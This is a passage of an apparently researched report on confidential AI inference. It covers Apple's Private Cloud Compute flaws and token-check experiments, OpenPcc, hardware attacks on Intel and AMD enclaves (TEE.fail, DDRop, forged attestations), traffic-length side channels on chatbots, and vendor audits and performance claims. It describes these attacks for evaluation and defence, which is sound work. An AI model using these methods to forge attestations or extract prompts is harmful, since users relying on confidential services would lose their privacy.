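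This routine appended each file name in the archive to the path of a temporary folder without checking the name. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a name beginning with several of these steps would lead out of the temporary folder. Whoever prepared the archive could therefore write files elsewhere on the node, with administrator rights, before the usual services had started.

Two safeguards could have prevented this. One was a function for validating the package configuration, but its body was empty in the published source code. The other was a hash of each package, but the hash was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

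Selmanaj used the flaw to redirect a node's telemetry, including telemetry from inference, to a server he controlled. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) describes the diverted material as data linked to the AI requests the server processed. Diverting this data breaches PCC's promises but is not the same as reading the prompts. Apple paid him $150,000, the maximum for obtaining sensitive information from a privileged network position.

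Apple says in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, that the flaw could leak sensitive information and that release 5E290.3 fixed it. GCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), from another vulnerability database, rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10. The effect on confidentiality is rated high, but the overall score is lower because the attacker needs access to a neighbouring network. As with the ratings in the WhatsApp reviews, this requirement is less reassuring when the attacker may be an insider.

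The flaw resembles the environment-variable problem in WhatsApp's service, where a server also accepted unsafe input during startup. In both cases, the faulty software was a genuine release, so its presence in the transparency log would not have warned anyone. Selmanaj's discovery is good evidence that outsiders can use Apple's materials to find real flaws. But anyone who opened the source file could see the empty function, so if it had been there since 2024, few people can have read that part closely.

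### Experiments on the live service

Dittmar and colleagues, from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Technical University of Darmstadt, examined the software on users' devices and sent their own requests to Apple's live servers. They worked on a Mac with some system protections switched off and confirmed their analysis on a special iPhone for security research. Apple's devices used the documented protocol, but the servers did not handle access tokens as Apple had described.

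As in Google's service, these tokens let Apple limit use without identifying the user. A device first receives a long-lived token and uses it to obtain batches of one-time tokens. Each request includes both kinds of token, with the long-lived one inside the encrypted part. Dittmar and colleagues altered the tokens stored on the Mac to see which requests would still succeed.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
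| Use tokens from another Mac, in any combination | Accepted |
| Use an expired one-time token | Rejected |
| Reuse a one-time token | Accepted two to five times, then rejected |
| Replace the whole long-lived token with zeros | Rejected |
| Replace its type, random number and signature with zeros | Accepted |

Apple's documentation says that the node checks whether the one-time token came from the long-lived token, but the mixed tokens worked. The published source code also contains a check of the long-lived token's signature, but Dittmar and colleagues conclude that it does not seem to be switched on.

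None of this exposes anyone's prompts, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. The main risk is to Apple's ability to block abusive users. But the signature result is a problem for anyone relying on public inspection, because reading the source code would have suggested that the live service made a check it did not make. Configuration may explain the discrepancy. A copy of the security guide's 2026 contents list kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, includes settings that Apple can update while a node is running, so a researcher who has examined the image may still not know how the live service behaves.

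The analysis also identified a limited privacy risk. Each one-time token comes with a random value that can link it to the device's long-lived token. Someone with both tokens and the random value could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple supplies all three only to the node that processes the request, so an attacker would probably have to compromise that node.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests, which they regard as support for Apple's claim that it stores nothing. This evidence is weak, because a server could copy every prompt without letting the copies affect later answers.

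Other researchers have attacked the tokens too. *OpenPcc* cites *Too Private to Tell*, a 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues on practical ways to steal tokens from Apple Intelligence.

### The move to Google's cloud

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding features, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software. Apple built the new models with technology from Google's Gemini family. NVIDIA says the models run on its Blackwell GPUs. InfoQ (2026) reports that the nodes with Apple's chips remain in service and that the companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions are involved.

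Apple kept its five requirements and still decides which software its devices will accept, but it no longer makes all the hardware. Apple says it keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the PCC fleet. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. If this works as described, one manufacturer's stolen key should not be enough to impersonate a node. It would also partly answer Trail of Bits' objection, because Apple would no longer be the only company vouching for the machine.

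Apple promised to publish all the binaries for the new nodes and to provide public research tools. It also plans to give researchers access through the bounty programme to live nodes in a research mode. This would improve on the virtual machine because researchers could test the software on the actual processors and GPUs.

It is unclear how much of this researchers have received. Apple said in June that the new nodes would gain their full protections gradually during a summer preview, and that it would publish an updated security guide later in the year. ConductAtlas's copy of the contents list has no chapter on Google Cloud. The bounty rules exclude reports about third-party hardware and software, so a researcher who found a flaw in an Intel or NVIDIA chip would have to report it to the manufacturer, even if it exposed PCC requests.

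Researchers also have more functions to inspect. The contents list includes image generation, analysis of home security video, and a "Multi-Turn Agent" that keeps a limited amount of information between requests. In 2024, Apple promised to delete a user's data after returning the response. Deleting the agent's information when the conversation ends may fit the spirit of that promise, but somebody has to verify that this happens.

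### OpenPcc: the same idea on ordinary hardware

*OpenPcc*, published in June 2026, applies Apple's approach to processors and GPUs that any company can buy. Its main objection to the original PCC, which Trail of Bits also raised, is that the company running the service also vouches for the hardware. In OpenPcc, Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the hardware, and someone else runs the service.

The paper uses public materials to grade existing designs on seven properties. Apple's design fully meets four: end-to-end encryption, deletion of user data, anonymity and remote attestation. It partly meets a fifth, reproducible builds. It fails on separating the operator from the hardware's guarantor and on using hardware that others can buy. The grades need some care because Google's service receives full marks for separating operator from guarantor, although according to the paper Google, like Apple,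 controls its own root of trust.

OpenPcc's threat model includes a service provider that installs altered software, a cloud operator that controls the host machines, and a malicious user who attacks the gateway that distributes requests. The provider and the operator may work together. The threat model excludes side channels, denial of service, and prompt injection. The protection depends on the secrets in Intel's and NVIDIA's chips remaining secure.

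The paper's experiments measured the slowdown by running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one H100 and comparing the same service with and without the hardware protection and attestation. They covered 16 combinations of prompt length (32 to 1,024 tokens) and number of requests processed together (one to 64), and each result was the median of 50 requests. With the protection and attestation, users waited a median of 6.73 per cent longer for the first token, and the model then produced tokens 3.78 per cent more slowly. The worst delay was 28.9 per cent, for a single short prompt, because the fixed time needed for attestation was large relative to the computation time.

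That fixed cost matters less when many requests share one attestation. If *N* requests share the roughly two-second attestation, the cost of each in milliseconds, including the client's checks, is

2,032 / *N* + 1.53

or about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and 3.6 for 1,000.

The percentages exclude the slowdown from the gateway, because the unprotected service used one too. With 64 long prompts at once, each request received 63 tokens per second when the model ran directly on the machine, but only 26 through the gateway without the protections. Most online services need something like a gateway, so the percentages are a fair measure of the slowdown from confidentiality. A company that runs its model directly can expect a larger slowdown than the percentages show.

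The prototype starts from an ordinary Debian Linux image, and its developers have not yet built the parts that would make public inspection possible: the reproducible image, the transparency log and the anonymising relay. The paper still gives OpenPcc full marks on all seven properties, so those marks describe the intended design. The attestation check also looks incomplete. The paper claims that measurements cover the firmware, the kernel and the application, but its description of the client's checks includes only one CVM measurement, the firmware's. A provider might therefore be able to alter the inference program without the client noticing. OpenPcc shows that the hardware protection is practical for a small model, but it does not yet show that outsiders can inspect such a service as they can inspect Apple's.

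### Interpreting a small number of reports

A commissioned review becomes outdated as the vendor changes its software, but outside researchers can keep inspecting Apple's releases for as long as it publishes them, and can compare each one with the last. They also choose their own questions. Apple did not hire Selmanaj or set the scope of Dittmar and colleagues' experiments, whose results contradicted Apple's documentation.

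But no one is obliged to inspect the software. NCC Group stated how long it spent on WhatsApp's service and which parts it examined, and no such record exists for PCC. Researchers who find nothing have little reason to publish, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether many experts have checked a component or none have.

The lower number of published flaws in PCC is therefore not evidence that it is more secure than WhatsApp's system, though it could well be. The two WhatsApp reviews reported about 42 flaws between them, far more than outsiders have documented in PCC. But many of those 42 were omitted precautions or weaknesses that the reviewers had not turned into a working attack. Hired reviewers routinely report such findings, whereas bounty hunters may get nothing for them.

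Apple could make the absence of reports more informative by publishing how many reports it receives for each part of the system, or by paying a firm to examine every major release and publish the results whether or not it finds a flaw. For the nodes in Google's cloud, the absence of reports means very little until researchers have had time to use the promised tools.

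## The TEE.fail attack: university tests of the hardware that reviews left out

The firms that reviewed the WhatsApp and Google services did not physically test the processors, but university researchers have tested processors of the same kinds. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that steals secrets from the protected memory of current Intel and AMD servers.

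### What the researchers recovered

The attacker needs physical access to a server with DDR5 memory, the current standard, and control of its operating system. The attacker's equipment records the encrypted data passing between the processor and the memory. Earlier research had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could use it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could do it for under $1,000.

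The team recovered attestation keys from machines with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors that had all of Intel's updates and a fully trusted status. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team recovered signing keys from a common encryption library running inside a CVM. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing a CVM's encrypted memory, made no difference because the equipment reads the data outside the processor.

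The AMD result is narrower, since Chuang and colleagues do not describe recovering AMD's attestation key. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's design keeps its attestation key in main memory, where the attack can reach it. The WhatsApp and Google services use AMD processors, so TEE.fail alone does not let anyone forge their attestations. The OpenPcc prototype is more directly exposed because it runs on an Intel processor.

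The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. Two similar attacks, published a few weeks earlier, worked only on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, recorded memory traffic and matched encrypted values to their contents. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory accesses to read and change protected data. It used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

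### Why the encryption reveals so much

Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the same input always produces the same output. The processor stores

C = E(K, a, P)

where P is the data, a is its address in memory, K is the encryption key and C is the resulting ciphertext. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice under the same key, the ciphertext is the same both times. An observer cannot decrypt it but can see that it has recurred. Suppose a program keeps the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address. The observer sees two ciphertexts there over time, and only has to find out once which of them means yes.

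Secret keys leak in a similar way. A program that signs a message uses intermediate values that depend on its key, and the researchers worked out the key by recognising the ciphertexts of those values. The attack works even if the program contains no mistake. The encryption library in the AMD test followed the usual precautions against attackers who measure how long a computation takes.

Randomised encryption would hide the repetitions. Intel's earlier SGX technology for personal computers had this protection, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Servers need far more, so Intel dropped it to support up to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update to existing processors can change how they encrypt memory. Software can reduce the leak by adding random data to what it stores, but the overhead is likely to be high.

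### One stolen key and many distant users

Someone with a stolen Intel key can write a report containing any approved measurement and sign it on an ordinary computer. The report passes the usual checks on a remote user's device, even though no TEE is protecting the data.

An attacker can extract the key from any suitable chip, so they can buy a server and attack it at home. This is why Trail of Bits objected to WhatsApp's app accepting any genuine AMD chip. The attacker must still route users' traffic to the fake server, which an insider may be able to do.

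Better protection for attestation keys would not solve the whole problem. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps contract data private. They took a private key directly from the protected program on one machine and used it to obtain the master key for the network. An insider at an AI company might likewise try to take the keys that decrypt prompts, but would need access to a server in the live service.

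### Borrowing another machine's GPU attestation

Phala Network's dstack is a toolkit for running ordinary applications inside Intel TDX virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues tested two applications that rely on it, a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine code and results) and a front end for a language model. They supplied a forged Intel attestation and a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in a different computer. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running without any TEE protection.

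The researchers did not have to break the GPU. NVIDIA's signature shows that a protected GPU exists, but the user relies on the CVM to confirm that it is using that GPU. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the CVM is the "trust anchor" for the GPU's protection. If the CVM's attestation is false, the GPU's attestation does not show where the prompt goes. Requesting a fresh GPU report would help little, because the attacker could forward the request to the real GPU and return its report.

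### The chip makers' replies

The team told Intel about the attack in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also kept its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

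In a longer statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel points to a 2021 publication that described these limits, and says it will not register the attacks as vulnerabilities. It advises anyone who relies on a platform to understand how it is physically protected.

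The manufacturers' exclusions predate the attack. Four months earlier, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) noted that Intel and AMD both excluded sophisticated physical attacks, such as probing a chip under a microscope. TEE.fail needs no microscope, so the exclusion now covers much cheaper attacks than that example suggests.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat that TEEs should address. Intel and AMD do not promise this protection in their documents, but providers of confidential inference promise something close to it. A company that rents servers from a reputable cloud provider may reasonably rely on the provider's guards, but a service that says even its operator cannot read prompts cannot rely on the operator's guards in the same way. Chuang and colleagues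 point out that many applications use server TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, even though these TEEs depend on the operator for physical security.

### Approved chips, custody records and seals

Since nobody can repair the memory encryption in existing chips, the proposed defences are meant to establish who holds a machine. Each server processor has a unique identifier. A user's device can compare the identifier in an attestation with a list of approved chips and reject any that isn't listed. A key stolen from an unlisted chip then fails, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip's identifier.

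A list's reliability depends on the evidence behind it, so several schemes add a signed record of custody. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a format in which an owner signs a statement that it owns a particular Intel machine. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same for chips from several manufacturers. In tests on an Intel TDX machine, it added about five milliseconds to verification. *Mind the Gap* presents Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the chip maker's attestation with one from the data-centre operator. Sakurai compares these schemes with others.

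| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD chips only; apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's POE | The owner | Intel chips only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that issues its own certificates | Users must trust that organisation's physical security |
| DCEA | The data-centre operator, through a separate security module | Adds 300 to 550 milliseconds and new ways to attack |
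| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations, by majority vote | Registration is costly |

To detect tampering, members of the Proof of Cloud alliance may also visit a machine in person or attach radio tags to it. Trail of Bits recommended numbered seals for Meta's servers for similar reasons, and Apple has an outside observer at its hardware checks.

These schemes work best against a thief who attacks a chip at home. They protect much less against the organisation that holds the machine, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines or tamper with them before delivery. An ownership certificate signed by an AI company therefore adds little protection for a user who distrusts that company. It helps more when a separate cloud provider holds the machines, or when outsiders inspect the seals.

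Using a separate cloud provider does not rule out a physical attack either. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes physical protection at the large cloud companies as extremely robust, but says it is unclear whether a government could compel those companies to attack their own TEEs.

### Attacks and hardware changes in 2026

In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack that makes the processor read old data from DDR5 memory as if it were current. The attack uses a device built from $159 worth of parts that makes some writes to memory disappear. The old data decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date.

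DDRop affects AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and the server version of Intel SGX. The most serious results concern TDX. With TDX in its default mode, the researchers read another customer's virtual machine and left no sign of tampering. Intel had suggested a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, as additional protection against Battering RAM. This mode would protect other customers' machines from DDRop, but an attacker could still start an altered virtual machine and give it the measurement of an approved one, which is what an operator would need to do to deceive users.

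The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier DDR5 equipment had to slow the memory down, whereas the new device runs at full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes and then do everything else in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre staff, suppliers and law enforcement among those who might gain the necessary access.

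Other attacks from 2026 need no physical access, so the chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks does not cover them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC server chips derive their attestation keys. The keys also depend on the firmware version, so an attacker with the secret could compute the key for fully updated firmware. This result strengthens the case for Trail of Bits' earlier advice that Meta use the fourth generation or later.

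XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change the memory of an AMD CVM or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software extract data from CVMs through traces left in the processor's cache, and AMD registered it as a vulnerability. An operator's engineer could more easily carry out either attack unnoticed than any attack that requires opening a server.

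Other research examines the connection between the user and the TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The team examined seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented the attack. SC Media names WhatsApp's Private Processing among the affected systems.

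Sakurai considers the danger more limited. If a service ties its attestation to a specific server key, the attacker must first steal a private key from the TEE or the chip. Sakurai assumes this requires a physical attack, because his analysis leaves out software flaws. Mior and the attack on third-generation EPYC chips weaken that assumption.

Hardware changes have not yet removed the underlying weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (2026) reports that Intel will drop SGX after that processor generation and concentrate on TDX. TDX currently uses the same deterministic encryption, so switching to it does not by itself fix the weakness. AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips in November, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* (2026), but these chips are for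 specialised equipment outside the data centre and are a separate product line from AMD's server processors.

### What the commissioned reviews assumed

NCC Group considered hardware attacks on WhatsApp's service infeasible if the service's logs identified Meta's chips. That condition would rule out the use of a chip attacked elsewhere, but not a device installed in one of Meta's own servers. NCC also left the AMD platform out of its review of Google's system.

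Trail of Bits took laboratory attacks on chips seriously but thought them less practical in a working data centre. DDRop weakens that reasoning, at least for Intel machines, because the step that defeats TDX worked every time and the attacker needs only one brief visit. DDRop also affects AMD processors, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestations only on Intel processors.

These results do not invalidate the firms' findings about code and configuration, but they weaken any broader conclusion that also relies on an untested assumption about the chips. Some of Meta's staff can presumably enter its data centres.

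### Message length and encrypted chatbot traffic

Academic work is also relevant to the risk that observers can see the length of encrypted messages. The WhatsApp reviewers considered this risk minor and Meta accepted it, but neither reviewing firm measured how much an observer could learn from the lengths.

Ordinary chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky (2024) inferred the lengths of the tokens from the sizes of the encrypted pieces, and trained a language model to guess the text from those lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29 per cent of the assistants' answers and inferred the topic of 55 per cent.

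In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft set an easier task. They trained classifiers to recognise from packet sizes and timing whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, such as money laundering. On many of the 28 models they tested, the classifier scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. They also considered an observer who watches 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For many models, every conversation the classifier then flagged was on the topic, and it found 5 to 20 per cent of all such conversations. Random padding, sending several tokens together and adding false packets each reduced the leak, but none stopped it.

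These figures do not transfer directly to WhatsApp's summaries. An observer can see a long series of sizes and pauses in a streamed answer, but only a single length when a summary is delivered in one piece. The *Whisper Leak* classifiers were also trained on many versions of a question about one topic, while a summary may cover a whole group's conversation. The anonymising relay does not protect against an observer on the user's own network, such as an internet provider, who already knows the user's address and can see the size of the traffic.

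The low ratings are defensible for short summaries. But a confidential chatbot that streams its answers is much more like the systems in the two studies, and a TEE does not disguise its traffic. Padding the total length, as both firms suggested to Meta, would not hide the timing of a streamed answer.

Trail of Bits found that the tokenising program's memory accesses might reveal text to a malicious host, and rated the finding informational. Academic researchers have since carried out this kind of attack on Intel TDX and reliably recovered users' prompts from a single record of memory accesses. The WhatsApp service runs on AMD processors, so its exposure has not been measured, but the rating is no longer a good reason to ignore the problem.

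### Peer review as a form of evaluation

TEE.fail and Battering RAM appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and DDRop went to another leading security conference. Before such a conference accepts a paper, other specialists judge whether its methods support its conclusions. Authors must describe their work in enough detail for others to repeat it. Some teams, including DDRop's, also release their designs and code.

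The chip makers received early notice of these attacks, but they did not set the scope of the research or decide whether the results would be published. Meta and Google had more influence over the reviews they paid for. The most damaging evidence about the processors comes from universities, probably because their researchers were more independent, although one of the DDRop researchers works for Google.

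Peer review also has gaps. Referees usually assess the paper without repeating the experiment. Conferences favour attacks that succeed, so their proceedings give little indication of how many serious attempts failed. The TEE.fail team also had no access to Meta's, Google's or Apple's data centres. It could show that an attacker can extract a processor's secrets in a laboratory, but not how long an intruder could work on a live server before somebody noticed. With the operator's consent, a commissioned reviewer could test this by trying a published attack on a server in the operator's data centre. None of the published reviews of the WhatsApp and Google services includes such a test.

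## Smaller vendors: the BlindAI audit and services that report on themselves

Smaller companies also sell confidential inference, and their customers often have little evidence beyond what the companies publish about themselves. In 2023, Mithril Security, a start-up in Paris, hired the French security firm Quarkslab to audit its open-source inference server, BlindAI.

### What Quarkslab examined

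BlindAI ran AI models inside Intel SGX, a type of TEE that isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Users sent their models and data through a client program, which checked the server's attestation. The audit took 40 days between January and March 2023, according to the vendor's announcement, Lauverjat's *BlindAI Passes an Independent Security Audit by Quarkslab*.

Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023) describe Quarkslab's audit of BlindAI. The auditors studied known attacks on SGX, drew up a threat model and tested the server within a fixed time. They reported one low-severity vulnerability and seven informational weaknesses, but nothing "critical or exploitable".

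In the announcement, Lauverjat fairly summarized those findings as "no major issues or vulnerabilities", but called the audit comprehensive without mentioning that it excluded the client. The omission matters because the client decides whether to trust a server. Goudarzi and colleagues had warned that attackers could easily use the client as a way in, and said Mithril should strengthen it too.

### Mithril's written response

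The low-severity finding was that a user could upload models until the server ran out of memory. Mithril Security writes in its *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* that it moved model uploads to a separate port for administrators. It acknowledges that other ways of overloading the server remained, but considers them outside its threat model because SGX does not guarantee availability.

Mithril rejected one finding. When BlindAI asked SGX's signing component for an attestation, BlindAI supplied zero where Quarkslab expected a random number. According to a comment in Intel's code, which Mithril quoted, the random number only helps a program notice a fake signing component sooner. The user's own check would catch the fake anyway, because the fake would lack the right key. Mithril's argument is sound. The number passes between two programs on the same machine, unlike the one Trail of Bits wanted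 Meta to add, which would come from the user's device.

Mithril's answer on debug mode is weaker. Its developers had not signed the protected program, and the launcher started unsigned programs in debug mode by default, which removes the protection. Citing Quarkslab's report, Mithril called this a usability issue because the client would check for debug mode. That answer depended on the client, which Quarkslab had not audited. Mithril later signed the program with a dummy key, so the launcher no longer started it in debug mode.

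Mithril also explained in its response that it had picked a little-used web server library because its staff could read all the code that might pose a risk under SGX. It acknowledged that it expected this library to contain bugs that a more widely used one would not.

### How the audit outlived the product

Quarkslab audited a preview of BlindAI, version 0.0.2. The audit did not cover Mithril's hosted BlindAI service or its planned version for Amazon's cloud. SGX works only on CPUs, so BlindAI could not use GPUs. In *Mithril Security Summer Update*, Millet called it "quite unrealistic" for large language models.

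Mithril therefore designed a system called BlindLlama from scratch. It ran on GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud and relied on a virtual Trusted Platform Module, a component that records which software a machine has started. As of April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, had recorded no changes to BlindAI's code since March 2024.

People continued to cite the audit. In September 2023, Huynh mentioned it and recommended BlindLlama in the same note in *Introducing BlindAI, an Open-Source, Privacy-Friendly AI Deployment in Rust*, although Quarkslab had audited only BlindAI. Millet later wrote that Quarkslab had "found no vulnerabilities", when it had found one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, built a trial system for controlling the use of AI models on top of BlindAI, which it described as "audited by Quarkslab". This is accurate for BlindAI but does not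 cover the code added for the trial.

### Four services on sale in 2026

Tinfoil runs open models in TEEs on AMD and Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Its *Security and Privacy FAQ* states that all its security-critical code is public. On every connection, Tinfoil's client software compares the server's attestation, which also covers the model weights, with a public log and refuses to send data if the two differ. Customers who call the web interface directly skip this check and can only examine the evidence afterwards. The company's home page, *Encrypted Cloud Compute*, mentions a "security audit" by Trail of Bits in one line, without a date, scope or result.

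Chutes runs models on machines that independent operators, called miners, contribute to its network. Its protections differ for workloads with and without TEEs, so customers have to select a confidential model to get the TEE protections. Chutes also offers encryption from the customer's device to the TEE, but only for some models and not by default, according to Agar's *Private AI inference*. Agar lists only Chutes' own pages as sources. Chutes has published its TEE software, and says in *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* that it is "building toward" full public access to attestations and software lists.

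0G routes requests to a network of providers and sorts its models into three tiers. In the private tier, the model runs inside a TEE. In the "verified routing" tier, a program inside a TEE forwards the prompt to an outside company, such as Moonshot or Tencent, and that company's data policy applies. The standard tier has no attestation. Of the 23 models 0G listed in July 2026, five were private, 12 used verified routing and six were standard.

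Five testers from the German security firm Cure53 spent 22 days on ExpressVPN's chatbot, ExpressAI, in March 2026, with access to the source code and a staging version of the service. Their full report, *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure 03.2026* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026), lists 19 findings, three of them high-severity. ExpressVPN fixed 13, including those three, and declined to fix four. The other two were false alarms.

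| Service | Source code | Live attestation | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Public, for all security-critical parts | Checked by its client software | One-line mention of an audit |
| Chutes | Public, for the TEE software | For confidential models | None mentioned |
| 0G | No claim about the private tier's server code | For the private tier; elsewhere at most for the route | None mentioned |
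| ExpressAI | Shared with Cure53 | Checked by the web client | Full report |

Apart from the ExpressAI row, the table records what the companies claim about themselves.

### Why self-reported results give limited assurance

A vendor that reports on its own security decides which attacks to consider. Tinfoil is more candid than most, since it lists hardware flaws and side channels among the threats it does not protect against, and links to TEE.fail. But it also says that public attacks on its hardware generally require physical access and "significant resources". This understates the risk, because TEE.fail uses cheap equipment and the software-only attacks of 2026 don't require physical access. Tinfoil's statement that its employees "have no path to" customers' prompts is true only if nobody uses such an attack.

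Vendors can also keep bad results private. Trail of Bits publishes the reports its clients clear for release, so the public cannot tell whether an unpublished report was favourable. Nothing suggests that Tinfoil is hiding a bad report, but a vendor with one could put the same line on its home page. ExpressAI's customers, by contrast, can read about serious flaws in its attestation check.

Outsiders cannot reproduce some vendors' claims. Pulse 2.0's *0G Private Computer Passes 250 Billion Tokens* relays 0G's figure of 15 million attestation proofs for 17 million requests. A customer can verify their own responses but cannot count everyone else's. Even a correct total would not show how many prompts stayed inside a TEE, because 0G also attests requests that it forwards to other companies.

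A product may change after its vendor makes a claim about it. In April, 0G Labs' *0G Private Computer* (2026) announced that every request ran inside a TEE and listed GLM-5 among the models. The claim was doubtful even then, because the same announcement says that Alibaba's cloud served one of the models. By July, 0G offered GLM-5 only through verified routing. According to 0G (2026), the company moved a newer version, GLM-5.2, into the private tier on 7 July and replaced it with GLM-5.3 on 3 September. A customer who relied on the April announcement could have been sending prompts to an outside company by the summer.

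### The speed cost of confidential GPUs

Performance figures are easier to check, because other people can rent the same hardware. Phala, the company behind the dstack toolkit, advertises "up to 99% efficiency" for protected H100 and H200 GPUs, which implies a slowdown of as little as 1 per cent. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Phala's research on the same GPUs and models, reports an average slowdown of under 9 per cent. The slowdown was close to zero only for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, running on the H100.

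Engineers at Mozilla's Anonym measured a larger cost. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, sent requests at a fixed rate to two models on one H100. With protection on, total output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for the smaller model and from 994 to 820 for the larger. They report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, but they divide the loss by the protected speed. Measured against normal speed, the losses are

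(1,459 − 1,239) / 1,459 = 15 per cent

and 17.5 per cent. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token.

The slowdown is even greater when a service keeps swapping models in and out of the GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found that throughput in that case was 45 to 70 per cent higher without protection, which means protection reduced throughput by 31 to 41 per cent.

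| Measurement | GPU and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Phala, advertised best case | H100 and H200 | 1% |
| *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | H100 and H200, average | Under 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, one model loaded | 15–17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100, models swapped | 31–41% |

Yin and Wang (2026), both on Phala's staff, offer an explanation for such differences in *The Serialized Bridge*. They found that a protected Blackwell GPU multiplies matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The slowdown occurs when data moves between the CVM and the GPU. Each transfer to the GPU has a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds, and transfers that normally overlap have to run one at a time. The sustained transfer speed to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. A large model that stays loaded loses little speed because it spends most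 of its time computing, but a service that swaps models loses more because it has to move all their weights to the GPU.

This account fits Phala's finding that larger models slow down less, but Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Their result may differ because their larger model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so it computes quickly and the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

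Software settings also affect performance. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27 per cent when serving language models on Blackwell, and in one test they recovered 57 per cent of the loss by changing one scheduling option. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from the vendor Confidential.ai, reports losses of 30 to 40 per cent with standard software and 1 to 3 per cent after tuning. Most of Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs on hardware they have since returned, so the figures are better evidence for the cause of the loss than for its exact size.

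Phala's 99 per cent is therefore a plausible best case for a large model under steady use. A customer who planned around it could have far less capacity than they need. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity on similar machines, then testing with the customer's own workload.

### When live attestation is worth more than an old audit

Vendors without a published audit can argue that published code and attestation are better than an audit. Tinfoil (2025) argues that if a company publishes all its code, anyone can search it for backdoors, and that attestation then shows that the server is running that code. BlindAI's history supports this view, because Quarkslab's findings applied to one preview version from early 2023, while an attestation identifies the program running when the user connects.

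But the argument works only if competent people have read the code. Lauverjat acknowledged that few users have the time and expertise to do so, and gave this as the reason for hiring Quarkslab. The attestation must also cover everything that can change the program's behaviour, and the attestation in the WhatsApp service that Trail of Bits reviewed did not.

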